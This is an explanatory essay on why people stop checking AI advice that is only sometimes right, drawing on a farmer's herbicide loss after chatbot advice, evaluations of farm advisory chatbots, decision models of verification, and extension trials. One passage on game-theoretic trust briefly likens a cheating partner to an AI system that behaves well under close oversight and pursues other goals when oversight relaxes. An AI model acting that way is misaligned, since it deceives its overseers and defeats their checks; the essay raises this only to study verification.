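# Why people stop checking AI advice that is only sometimes right, with evidence from farming

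## What does it mean to check advice, and how reliable are AI farm advisers?

People who repeatedly take advice from the same source must decide each time whether to check it before acting. Farmers have long faced that decision with government field officers, seed and pesticide shops, and phone advice lines. Many now face it with chatbots, as does anyone who asks an AI system questions at work. These systems are intermittently reliable, meaning they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with no clear sign of which. Checking every answer would use up much of the time the adviser saves, but a user who never checks risks acting on wrong answers. Agricultural economists, psychologists who study automation, and computer scientists have studied what people do between those extremes and why many check less over time.

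凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 67-year-old farmer surnamed Wu, in Chuzhou, Anhui province, who asked a chatbot in July 2026 how to rid his sesame of weeds and insects. He had used it for more than a year, asking it things like when to spray and fertilise. At first he only half believed its answers, but they were mostly good, and in time he followed them completely. On 10 July it gave him a full spraying plan with two herbicides and two insecticides. One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which soybean growers use to kill broad-leaved weeds. Sesame is also broad-leaved, and staff at a nearby pesticide shop knew that fomesafen must not be used on it. The day after Wu sprayed, the seedlings were dying faster than the weeds, and he lost 150 mu (about ten hectares). He had never noticed the small type at the top of the conversation warning that AI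 output might contain errors and needed checking.

This case involves trust, reliance and checking, which are different things, though people often treat them as one in everyday speech. *Trust* is the belief that an adviser's advice is good, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. *Reliance* is acting on the advice, whether or not the person has checked it. *Checking*, or verification, is testing the advice against evidence that does not come from the adviser, before or after acting. Wu's trust had grown over a year, he relied on the advice completely, and on the day that mattered he checked none of it. Trust does not always predict the other two. A farmer who doubts the chatbot may follow it anyway because there is nobody else to ask, and one who trusts it may still try the spray on a corner of the field.

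Wu's loss also fits the definition of *over-reliance*, which is acting on wrong advice when checking would have been worth the effort. *Calibration* is the match between how far a person relies on an adviser and how often that adviser is right. Wu's calibration may have been reasonable for routine questions and very poor for herbicides. His *feedback*, the information a user gets about whether earlier advice was right, had been favourable for a year. After the crop died he asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, and its reply named fomesafen. Asking a day earlier might have saved the field, but it would not have counted as checking, because the evidence would still have come from the adviser.

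Farm studies often cover trust and reliance but not checking. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 800 users of AI advisers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. It reports how willing farmers were to recommend the service, which is close to trust, and whether they had applied the advice, which is reliance. It does not report how many had tested the advice first.

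### Ways to check

| Check | What it costs a farmer | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a second source | A phone call, a trip to a shop, or days of waiting for a field officer | Open the original document, search elsewhere, ask a colleague |
| Try it on a small plot | A little land and input, plus a wait of a day (weedkiller) to a season (seed) | Run the code on test data, try the formula on one row |
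| Inspect the crop | A walk through the field, and the skill to read symptoms | Redo the arithmetic, read the answer against the facts of the case |
| Compare with a neighbour | A conversation, and often a wait for the neighbour's harvest | Compare with how someone else did the same task |

Wu had easy ways to check the advice. 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), another Chinese report, names the chatbot as Doubao and lists the public help available to him, including the 12316 farm hotline, where technicians answer questions on pesticides, and township technicians who visit fields. He could also have sprayed a test strip first, which would have delayed the job by about a day, since the damage showed within that time. Inspecting the crop before spraying would have told him little. Inspection is more useful for diagnosing a sick plant, but it takes skill because disease, insects, poor nutrition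 and bad weather can leave similar marks on a leaf.

Farmers can check advice through their own trials, which economists call *environmental learning*, or by learning from other people, which they call *social learning*. A neighbour who took the same advice from the same chatbot adds no evidence until there is a result to look at. A second chatbot's agreement may also add little, because it may draw on the same web pages as the first.

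Some of the time AI advisers save is time people used to spend checking. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, interviewed Kenyan users of a farm chatbot built by the non-profit Digital Green. Many of the keenest users were people other farmers go to for answers. Before the chatbot, they searched online, verified what they found and consulted supervisors; now they pass on its reply at once. Another user was glad to have saved a vet's fee when her cow had lumpy skin disease, though a vet could also have given her a second opinion.

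### Three older advisers

An extension agent is a field adviser, usually employed by a government or a charity, who brings farmers technical advice. Most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*. Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, in *Grounding AI in practice*, put the recommended ratio at about 1 to 500 and the actual one in many countries nearer 1 to 5,000. An agent who made four farm visits on each of 250 working days could see 1,000 farmers once a year, or 5,000 farmers once every five years. Four visits a day is a generous estimate, because salaries take up most extension budgets and leave little for travel. In Bangladesh, most farmers who reach an officer get advice in person and not at the point of decision, according to the introduction to *KrishokChat* (2026), a test set for farm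 advice in Bengali.

An input dealer is a shopkeeper who sells seed, fertiliser or pesticide and often advises farmers on what to buy. Dealers earn by selling, and Davis and colleagues warn that farmers risk exploitation when advice is tied to sales. Davis and colleagues and the World Bank both count extension agents, but neither gives a matching figure for dealers, who reach only the farmers who come into the shop. Dealers can still know the right answer, as the shop near Wu's farm did about fomesafen. Their sales motive matters more when a farmer is deciding whether to spray at all.

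Phone services send farmers texts or recorded messages, or take their calls, and governments or charities usually pay for them to reach many people cheaply. The World Bank says a digital advisory service run by the state government of Odisha, in India, has reached 7 million farmers. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues cite earlier research in which text reminders to sugarcane growers in Kenya cost two US cents each and raised yields by 8%. But in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one farmer in ten uses any digital farm technology. A World Bank article puts the cost of extension at around $5 per farmer a year, and under $1 where AI and human advisers work together, but it also gives a current delivery cost of about $1.50.

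### How an AI farm adviser produces an answer

Collis and colleagues follow one question through a typical system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones and asks in Swahili when to plant. Speech recognition turns her voice into text, and a translation model turns the text into English. The software classes the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, which it fetches. It then searches a store of farming documents for planting advice, and a language model writes a reply from the forecast and the retrieved passages. The system translates the reply into Swahili and converts it to speech, and she hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

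Farmer.Chat (now spelled FarmerChat) works along these lines, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Its document store holds research papers, training manuals, tables of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos. Software cuts these into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a farmer asks a question, the system rewrites it to take account of the conversation so far, splits it into smaller questions if needed, and finds the passages closest in meaning. A model ranks those passages by relevance, and a language model writes the answer from the best ones.

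Errors can enter at each of these steps. Collis and colleagues found that in Hindi, the system turned one pronunciation of "mushroom" into "mosquitoes", and translation models sometimes translated a spelling of the word for paddy rice as "money". Retrieval can also go wrong, as in an answer shown by Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues that confused bacterial blight with coffee late blight. The store may also lack the information. Gaps in content accounted for 66% of the unanswered questions in their 2024 deployment, but this failure is fairly harmless because the farmer can see that no answer has come. It is worse when the language model adds a claim that no passage supports, which is one reason Collis and colleagues say that retrieval "is not a full safety mechanism".

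Other errors occur because the system never receives the relevant facts. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what the plot grew last year and what the farmer has already applied. The right pesticide depends on national law, and *Pezego-HITL* (2026) says that language models lack grounding in such rules. It describes a design for Ghana in which extension officers verify each draft before the farmer sees it. All these systems have a curated knowledge base. Doubao's customer service told reporters that the software has none of its own and assembles public information from the web.

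The farmer sees none of this. A reply built on a misheard word arrives in the same fluent voice as a sound one.

### How often the answers are right

The most detailed recent figures come from Digital Green itself. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, had four specialists with five to ten years' experience correct answers to real farmers' questions from Bihar, and broke the corrected answers into single facts, such as one dose at one date. They then compared models' answers with those facts on 1,197 questions held back from training. They measured recall, the share of the experts' facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision, the share of the model's facts that appear on the experts' list. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 28.5% on recall and 64.9% on precision. After further training on a large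 set of farm facts, its recall rose to 58.7% and its precision fell to 54.9%.

A statement missing from the experts' list may still be true, so a precision of 65% does not mean that a third of the advice was false. But low recall means the farmer gets an incomplete answer, perhaps without the dose or the safety interval.

Scores also varied by topic. For a smaller model trained on the same kind of facts, the combined score (F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged 61% on irrigation, 56% on pests and 45% on when to harvest. It was 23% for when to harvest vegetables. The breakdown is based on only 211 questions, but the order makes sense because irrigation advice is fairly standard, while harvest timing depends on the variety, the weather and the market.

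For a case like Wu's, outright contradiction of the experts is a more telling measure. Among 200 pesticide questions, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues counted about six contradictions from untrained models and about three from the trained system. In each condition, they found at most two cases of a dose more than double the recommended one. If six in 200 is roughly right, a farmer who asks a handful of pesticide questions a season could go for years without getting a dangerous answer. The counts are too small to rely on heavily, and the models are mostly from the GPT-4o generation, well behind those available by late 2026.

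Experts give higher ratings when they judge whole answers. Collis and colleagues had agronomists in Kenya and India rate several models' replies to 114 questions in English on correctness, relevance and three other qualities. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant difference between models. This result and the previous one can both be true, because an agronomist may find nothing wrong with an answer that omits half of what a colleague would have included. The questions were also in clean English, without errors introduced by speech recognition or translation.

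Diagnosis from photographs looks weaker. In *AgriGym*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models plant-health cases with pictures, and let them zoom in and search a knowledge base before answering. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 4 against an expert's reply. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, averaged 2.63, and GPT-4o itself averaged 1.70. Two agricultural experts separately graded 40 of the cases. The team compared one expert's scores with GPT-4o's, and they ranked the answers in nearly the same order. None of the ten was a top model of late 2026, so the top models would probably do at least as well. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that more than a million farmers use FarmerChat, and that pest and disease diagnosis, often from photos, is among the main things they ask about.

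Luo and colleagues also graded the evidence behind each answer. In 13.8% of 8,188 cases run with one open model, the answer was adequate but the search that led to it was not. A user who judges an answer by its supporting evidence would therefore sometimes reject good advice.

In an older evaluation of Farmer.Chat, Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) reported that the system answered about 75% of questions, that 71% of the material it retrieved was relevant, and that nearly 80% of its answers were highly faithful. A language model did the scoring, and "faithful" meant that an answer matched the retrieved passages, whether or not they were correct. Even a perfect score against experts would not show whether a farmer can understand the advice or buy what it calls for. In *Beyond the model*, Kpodo (2026) argues that evaluators should test usability and trust along with accuracy.

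### Why look at farms

Farmers come back to the same adviser. In Kenya, Farmer.Chat's 8,805 users had asked more than 225,000 questions within about a year of its launch, or about 25 each. Farmers act on the answers with their own money. The results usually come late and are hard to separate from everything else that affected the crop. Wu was unusual in seeing his mistake overnight. Farmers who follow advice on seed or fertiliser see the results at harvest, after a season of rain and pests.

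Advice is easier to check in some office work than in farming, and harder in other office work. A programmer can run the code within seconds and undo the damage if it fails, which a sesame grower cannot do. But a farmer can split a field and try two treatments side by side, while someone with a letter to send can usually send only one version. Farmers also tend to ask about the same few crops year after year, whereas an office worker may ask about a contract and then a spreadsheet, and a good answer about one is little evidence that the answer about the other will be good. Davis and colleagues also point out that the older advisers were people, whom a farmer could question further or hold to account. Applying the evidence from farmers to chatbot users is therefore an inference, and it is safer when those users also learn slowly and uncertainly whether the advice was good than when they can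 test it in a minute.

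## When is checking worth what it costs?

A farmer with spraying advice in hand can act on it at once or check it first. Suppose the advice has a chance p of being wrong, and acting on wrong advice loses her L. Acting at once then costs her p × L on average. A check costs c and finds an error, if there is one, with probability d. Some errors still get past her, so if she checks, her average cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

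p × d × L > c

or, put another way, when the error rate p is above c ÷ (d × L). L is the loss she avoids by catching the error, so it already allows for the trouble of putting things right.

Factories have long faced the same choice with incoming parts. In 1986 W. E. Deming, a writer on quality control, proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, the factory should inspect every part, and otherwise none. This is the rule above with d equal to 1. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault with Deming's logic but points out that the cost of a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The cost of an error is easier to assess for farmers, since a field of sesame has a price, but hardly anyone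 knows how often the chatbot is wrong.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model when checking is worthwhile for employees who hand tasks to an AI system. Their "verification surplus" is the AI's error rate, times the chance of detecting an error, times what the worker gains by redoing the task, minus what the worker gives up to verify. Workers in the model choose how much effort to put into checking, and the best amount can change abruptly. If the first few minutes of a check find almost nothing, a light check is pointless, so the best choice jumps from no checking to a good deal of it as the worker gets better at spotting errors. Two workers of nearly equal skill can therefore sensibly behave quite differently, and a worker who loses a little of that skill may stop checking altogether.

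For Wu, the sesame grower, spraying a test strip first would very likely have exposed a harmful plan (d close to 1) and would have delayed the full spraying by about a day (c). Suppose 3% of such spraying plans would ruin a crop, a pessimistic guess based on Digital Green's pesticide counts. The test strip was then worthwhile if a day's delay would lose less than 3% of the crop. Inspecting the plants before spraying had almost no chance of exposing a harmful plan (d near zero), so it wasn't worthwhile however large the possible loss.

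The rule compares only two options, checking advice and acting on it unchecked. It omits a third, ignoring the advice, which may be better when an adviser is often wrong and hard to check. It also leaves out false alarms, where a check makes good advice look wrong. People may not decide this way at all. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that chatbot users check answers out of routine, whatever they think of them. The rule is a standard for judging users' behaviour and may not describe it accurately.

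### Sixteen clean checks

If a user's checks catch every error (d = 1), and she pays 5 for each check and loses 100 by acting on a wrong answer, checking is worthwhile whenever the adviser is wrong more than 5% of the time.

She does not know the error rate, so she starts with a guess and revises it. We can model her starting belief as a Beta(1,4) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. This treats her as having already seen one wrong answer and four right ones, so her first estimate of the error rate is 20%. Each check that finds no error adds one right answer, so after n checks with no errors her estimate is 1/(5 + n).

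| Clean checks so far | Estimated error rate | Expected loss if she skips the next check | Does the next check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 10% | 10 | Yes |
| 15 | 5% | 5 | Breaks even |
| 16 | 4.8% | 4.8 | No |

If she checks when the two sides are equal, she stops after 16 clean checks. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, not even the common one of giving rare errors too little weight.

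But she may have been lucky. If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of 16 clean checks in a row is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%. At least that share of users will stop checking too early, and each unchecked answer will then cost them 10 on average, when a check would have cost 5. Others will find an error and keep checking, but later have a clean run long enough to bring their estimate of the error rate back below 5%. For example, a user who finds one error in the first 16 checks will stop at 36 checks if she finds no more. In total, about a quarter of users will eventually stop checking an adviser they should check every time.

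Weak checks make this worse. If a check catches only half of the errors, an adviser that is wrong 20% of the time is as likely to pass 16 checks in a row as an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time and faces perfect checks. A user who takes every pass as proof of a right answer will be equally reassured by both.

### Why stopping sustains itself

Once she stops checking, her estimate stays at 4.8%. If only checks reveal errors, she can ask another thousand questions and act on a hundred wrong answers without learning anything that would make her start again.

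Some errors become obvious without a check, as Wu's did by the next morning, but by then he had already incurred L. Others, such as a wrong fertiliser dose that cuts the harvest by a tenth, may never be noticed. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates a population of AI users who learn the truth about an answer only by verifying it. When they accept an answer unverified, they get a weaker signal that is biased towards optimism, since an answer that caused no visible trouble looks like a good one. Under that assumption, a user's trust can keep rising after she stops checking.

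Economists study this kind of problem as a *bandit*, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it, so each play is both a bet and a source of information. A two-armed bandit has two machines. In a one-armed bandit, the gambler chooses between one unknown machine and an option whose payout she already knows. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, explain that the one-armed problem is often a matter of deciding when to stop playing the unknown machine, because once the gambler switches to the known option, she learns nothing new and has no reason to switch back.

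Checking is like playing the unknown machine. In the worked example, compared with acting unchecked, a check loses 5 if the answer was right and gains 95 if it was wrong. The user does not know how often a check will gain, and she learns nothing about this by leaving the answer unchecked.

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied the bandit problem to a shopkeeper who does not know how demand responds to price. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy is not, in general, certain to learn this, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. An optimal policy can lead the seller to settle on the worse price for good, an outcome McLennan later called *incomplete learning*.

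Harrison and colleagues show how this happens with the example of a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. Under one, the best price is about 0.78, and under the other it is about 1.33. At a price of 1, half of the customers buy under either curve, so the seller can't learn which curve is true from any number of sales at that price. A seller who always picks the price that looks best for the next customer can drift towards 1 and stay there, earning less than they would at the best price. Similarly, a user learns nothing about an adviser from an unchecked answer, because it looks the same whether the adviser is good or bad.

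### A user who looks ahead

The user in the worked example considers only her current question. A check also helps her decide whether to check later advice, and a user who counts that benefit will keep checking for longer.

After 16 clean checks, a seventeenth costs her 5 and saves 4.76 on average, a net loss of 0.24. But it has a 1 in 21 chance of finding an error, which would raise her estimate of the error rate to 2/22, or 9.1%. Each later check would then save about 4.1 more than it costs. Multiplied by the 1 in 21 chance, that is an average gain of about 0.19 for each future question, so the seventeenth check is worth making if she expects to ask at least two more questions. With 100 questions still to come, by the same reasoning she would keep checking until at least 30 answers in a row were correct. An adviser that is wrong 10% of the time would give 30 correct answers in a row only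 about 4% of the time, compared with 18.5% for 16 in a row.

Looking ahead reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, describe "learning traps", in which a rational person's choices become less and less informative while she is still unsure of the truth. They prove that this can happen even to someone who values what she might learn, though their proof covers only people who give the future fairly little weight. Rothschild's result also depends on discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. Kelly proved in 1981 that without discounting, the corresponding rule does lead to complete learning, according to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019). A farmer who may change crops or phones next year has good reason to discount later gains.

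People may stop checking sooner than is optimal in theory. Hudja and Woods found that subjects in a laboratory one-armed bandit were less willing to explore the unknown option than an optimal player would be, possibly because they misjudged what exploring would bring. With several unknown options, subjects tend to explore too much. Checking advice is closer to the one-armed case, but the subjects in these experiments chose between payoffs without receiving any advice.

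### When the adviser changes

So far we have treated the error rate as fixed. In practice, a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and a new pest can make last year's good advice wrong. A user who has stopped checking will still have her 4.8% figure, which describes the adviser before the change.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, studied a seller whose demand curve switches at random. They found that the best policy falls into one of two very different regimes, depending on how often demand switches and how heavily the seller discounts the future. In one, he experiments heavily and keeps track of the changes. In the other, he experiments moderately, tracks the changes poorly, and ends up "trapped" in using only some of the actions open to him. A small difference in either factor can move him from one regime to the other. The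 study is about pricing, but if checking advice works the same way, two farmers in similar circumstances could sensibly have very different checking habits.

A single error also matters more if the error rate can change. Suppose the user has had 100 clean checks and then finds a mistake. If she believes the error rate never changes, her estimate rises only from about 1% to 1.9%, still well below 5%, so she carries on without checking. Baudin, by contrast, recommends full inspection when a parts supplier with three defectives in its last million units delivers another one. After such a good record, the new defective is strong evidence that something has gone wrong at the supplier, and the factory should inspect everything until it is confident again. His advice suits AI advisers better than continuing without checks, at least when the error comes soon after an update.

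### When reliability depends on the question

Now suppose 80% of the farmer's questions are routine and the other 20% are about local pests. If the adviser is wrong on 2% of the routine questions and 30% of the pest questions, its average error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%.

That average is above 5%, so a farmer who knew only the average would check everything, at a cost of 5 per question. Checking nothing would cost her 7.6. If she knew the two rates and checked only the pest questions, she would lose 2 on each routine question and pay 5 on each pest question. That averages 2.6 per question, so knowing where the adviser is weak would cut her costs by nearly half.

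Her own record can easily mislead her. If her first 16 checks are all on routine questions, there is a 72% chance that they find no errors. She then applies her estimated error rate of 4.8% to a pest question with a true error rate of 30%, and skips a check that costs 5 and would save 30. Wu's record may have been like this.

Keeping a separate record of the adviser's accuracy on each topic would help, though each record would grow slowly. It is reasonable to let results on one topic count somewhat toward similar ones. A wrong answer about one insect should lower a farmer's opinion of the adviser on other insects, but hardly affect her opinion of it on irrigation. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a good toolkit II*, make a similar point about hiring, where a manager who sees how one employee performs also learns something about candidates with similar qualifications.

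Difficult questions may also be more expensive to check. In one version of Huang and colleagues' model, the AI's success rate falls from 100% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest, while the cost of a given amount of checking triples. A user who skips expensive checks to save money then skips them where most of the errors are. In a broad sensitivity analysis of Biswas's simulation, difficulty mattered more than any other factor tested. He measured how often users accepted a wrong answer unchecked, counting partly wrong answers as half. The figure rose from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard ones with a poor AI system, and with a good system it was still 0.16 on hard tasks.

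### The case for checking less

Checking less can still be the right response to a good adviser. If an adviser is wrong 2% of the time, each check in the worked example costs 5 and saves an average of 2, so checking 100 answers wastes about 300. About 72% of that adviser's users will rightly stop after their first 16 checks.

Game theory supplies the strongest version of this defence. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring, so they measure a fall in checking, whatever the person believes. Their simulated players meet the same partner over about 50 rounds and must give up some of their payoff to find out whether the partner cooperated. One strategy checks every round until the partner has built up a good record, then checks a quarter of the time. If it catches the partner cheating, it returns to checking every round.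 When cheating was tempting and checking used up a moderate amount of payoff, this strategy did better than checking every round. Players who cooperated without ever checking almost died out. An earlier paper on the same strategy, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), predicts that people will behave even more like this with machines, because machines are likely to be harder to check.

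Part of the strategy's success does not carry over to advice, because it comes from overlooking a partner's accidental slips and so avoiding a cycle of retaliation. A farmer gains nothing by overlooking a wrong dose. The game also includes a partner who cooperates until checks become rare and then cheats, as a dealer with old stock to sell might. Perret and colleagues compare this partner to an AI system that behaves well under close oversight and pursues other goals when oversight relaxes. A user who checks a quarter of the time will take four rounds on average to catch such a partner, and one who checks 4% of the time will take 25.

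Checking less can make a user's decisions worse even when it benefits her overall. Suppose she knows that the adviser's error rate has fallen from 6% to 4%. Before, she checked every answer, lost 5 per question by doing so, and acted on no errors. Now she checks nothing, loses 4 per question on average, and acts on four wrong answers in every hundred. She is better off by 1 per question, but anyone who depends on her work is affected only by the errors. Huang and colleagues are mainly concerned with this conflict of interests. In their standard example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, so the worker stops checking well before the employer would want her to. A farmer usually bears her own losses, but not those of a neighbour whose crop her spray drifts onto.

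In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study when AI advice lowers the quality of decisions, leaving aside the effort it saves. They prove that advice never does this when there are only two possible states of the world, but that it can when there are three. In their medical example, a patient may be at low risk, be severely ill, or have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to stop ordering tests, when without it she would have ordered some and learned something useful. The two-state result also assumes that checking takes less effort as the doctor becomes surer. A phone call to an agronomist takes the same effort however sure the farmer is, so the result may not apply to her even when there are only two possible states.

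The defence therefore holds when p × d × L, plus the check's value for later decisions, is less than c. Here p must be the adviser's true error rate on this kind of question at this time, and L must include losses that fall on other people. The defence fails whenever the true sum is greater than c, however low the user's estimate is. A lucky run, a change in the adviser or a record built on easier questions can each leave her estimate below c when the true sum is above it, and if she has stopped checking she will have no way of noticing.

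*When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as AI systems make fewer errors, checking serves less to catch them and more to keep trust calibrated. Occasional checks are the obvious safeguard, but they work slowly. Suppose the user in the worked example checks one answer in ten at random, at a cost of only 0.5 per question, and the adviser's error rate rises to 10%. On average, she will ask 100 questions before a check finds an error. At the rate Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users ask questions, that would take about four years. A farmer who asks so few questions would do better to check answers about new crops or unfamiliar chemicals, and those given in the weeks after an update.

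## How do farmers come to trust extension agents and phone advice?

The user in the worked example learned about her adviser only by checking its answers. Real farmers also consider what an adviser seems to stand to gain and what their neighbours think, so they can come to trust an adviser without testing its advice. The most detailed evidence on how this happens comes from a phone service for cotton growers in the Indian state of Gujarat.

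### A phone line for cotton growers

Avaaj Otalo, a phone advice service, rang farmers every week with a recorded message about weather, pests and crops. Farmers could also leave questions on a free hotline, and an agronomist at a local charity, the Development Support Centre, recorded replies. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'ising Agricultural Advice*, tested the service on 1,200 cotton-growing households with mobile phones, 30 in each of 40 villages. A scratch-card lottery split them into three groups of about 400. One group got free access to the service. Another got free access plus a yearly invitation to a session of about two and a half hours with the charity's staff. The control group got neither. Surveyors interviewed the households in 2011, before the service began, and again one and two years later.

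Nearly nine in ten farmers with access called the line at least once over the two years, and 40% asked a question. On average they spent seven hours on the service, including more than four hours listening to the weekly messages. Their trust in farm advice given by mobile phone rose from nearly 0 to above 6 on a 10-point scale.

That jump probably overstates how many minds the service changed. The scale ran from 1 to 10, but the control group's average at the start was 0.6, so surveyors must have recorded many farmers as zero. Presumably these farmers had never had advice by phone, since only about 9% had used any. If that 9% rated it 6.5 and everyone else counted as zero, the average would be about 0.6. Much of the rise may therefore reflect farmers forming an opinion for the first time.

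Farmers with access were also 66 percentage points more likely to say they used phone advice in farming decisions. They relied less on input dealers, who earn commission, for advice on cotton pesticides, and less on their own past experience for decisions about fertiliser. But by the end of the trial they were consulting dealers slightly more often about cotton fertiliser.

The move away from past experience matters because a farmer's own results are among the few things she can check a recommendation against. But the surveyors asked only for the most important source behind each decision, so a farmer who named the phone line may still have compared its advice with last year's crop. Cole and Fernando did not measure whether anyone did this.

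Farmers with access also spent about 8% more on inputs, mainly on irrigation and seed, but Cole and Fernando found no systematic gain in yield or profit. Their main estimate for cotton was an extra 3 kg an acre on a base of 695, with a standard error of 14. They think the trial was probably too small to be conclusive. It had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 11.5% in cotton yields or 17.5% in profits, but a review they cite puts the average yield gain from digital farm advice at about 4%. So trust grew without a measured gain in yield or profit, though the trial could have missed a small one.

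If 1,200 households were too few to reveal a 4% gain, a single farmer was unlikely to notice one by comparing this year's harvest with last year's, since harvests vary for so many other reasons. The trust probably came from somewhere else, and the weather messages are a plausible source. More than a quarter of the weekly calls included a forecast, farmers used the phone more for weather than for any other topic, and anyone can see within days whether it has rained. A farmer who found the forecasts good may have gone on to trust the pesticide advice as well, which would be the same mistake as judging a chatbot's pest advice by its record on routine questions. Cole and Fernando did not test this explanation.

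Most of these results are also farmers' own reports, and people who have had a free service for two years may want to please. Two of Cole and Fernando's findings are somewhat reassuring. Farmers with access did not report using the phone more for market prices, which the service never provided, and 55.5% said they had called in with a question, close to the 53.5% recorded in the server logs. Trust has no such log, so the closest measure is what farmers would pay. At the end of the trial, the researchers offered nine-month subscriptions for sale. Control farmers bid about 72 rupees ($1.18) on average, and farmers who had used the service bid about 18 rupees more. That increase is real but much less striking than the one in trust scores, and both bids were well below the $7 it cost to provide the service for that long.

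### Did the phone replace the neighbours?

A farmer who can ring an agronomist has less need to ask the farmer next door. If she stops asking, she loses an easy way to check the agronomist's advice. In *Seeking the treated*, Fernando (2021) used the same trial to see whether this happened. Each farmer named up to three people they most often discussed farming with.

Farmers with the phone service relied a little less on advice from these peers, by 0.13 standard deviations on an index covering several kinds of decision. But the service didn't change how often they talked to peers. Before the trial, about 80% of farmers discussed farming with a peer every week. Farmers with the service also gave more advice themselves, and were about 8 percentage points more likely to recommend an input to a peer.

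One of Fernando's survey questions comes close to measuring whether farmers check advice. Surveyors asked farmers whether they had learned anything by looking at a peer's fields. About a third had done so before the trial, and the phone service changed that share by less than one percentage point. Farmers were still learning from each other's fields, but surveyors didn't ask whether they were using them to check the phone advice.

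Trust also seems to have spread to people who had hardly used the service. Fernando found that control farmers whose peers had access would pay about 45% more for a subscription than control farmers whose named peers all lacked it. Farmers who had the service themselves would also pay about 45% more than that group. The control farmers may have been responding to good results in their neighbours' fields, or just to their neighbours' enthusiasm. Much of what farmers with access told their peers came from the phone line, so their word was not an independent check on it.

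### Whom do farmers believe?

Farmers do not always follow the adviser they trust most. In *Social Learning and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2014) compared three kinds of messenger in 120 villages in Malawi, with 48 more villages as a control group. In some villages the government extension agent taught a new technique directly. In others the agent trained either one "lead farmer", who was better educated and had more land than most, or five "peer farmers", chosen as ordinary villagers. The technique was, depending on the district, either pit planting (sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture) or making compost from crop residues.

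Half of the messengers of each type could earn a reward, such as a bicycle for an agent or a bag of seed for a peer farmer. To earn it, they had to raise other villagers' knowledge of the technique in the first year and their use of it in the second. The rewards were worth about $80 per village, regardless of the type of messenger.

Villagers rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and better at farming than peer farmers. They saw peer farmers as more like themselves, and 43% said the average peer farmer had a farm about the same size as theirs, compared with 34% for lead farmers. When there was a reward, peer farmers persuaded the most people. The table gives the increase in adoption over the control villages, in percentage points, from the 2014 paper and a later summary, J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*.

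| Messenger, with a reward | Pit planting (2014 paper) | Pit planting (J-PAL) | Composting (2014 paper) | Composting (J-PAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 5.5 | No increase | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

The two sets of figures differ on whether agents or lead farmers did better with composting, but peer farmers rank first in every column. Peer farmers who got no reward barely learned the techniques themselves and persuaded almost nobody.

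BenYishay and Mobarak think the peer farmers succeeded because they were similar to the farmers they taught. A farmer wants to know how a technique will do on her own land, and the experience of someone with a similar farm is better evidence of that than a richer farmer's. The comparison with lead farmers is imperfect because a village had five peer farmers but only one lead farmer. But when BenYishay and Mobarak compared villages with about the same number of messengers per household, peer farmers with rewards still did much better.

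Villagers rated peer farmers who were rewarded as more honest and knowledgeable than those who were not, even though the reward depended on adoption, much as a dealer's income depends on sales.

This trial measured both trust and reliance. Enumerators visited farms to look for pits and compost heaps, so the evidence of reliance does not come only from farmers' reports. Peer farmers who were offered rewards also adopted the techniques themselves, so their neighbours could inspect a plot before deciding. BenYishay and Mobarak argue that these plots had a demonstration effect, but did not record whether individual farmers had inspected one before adopting.

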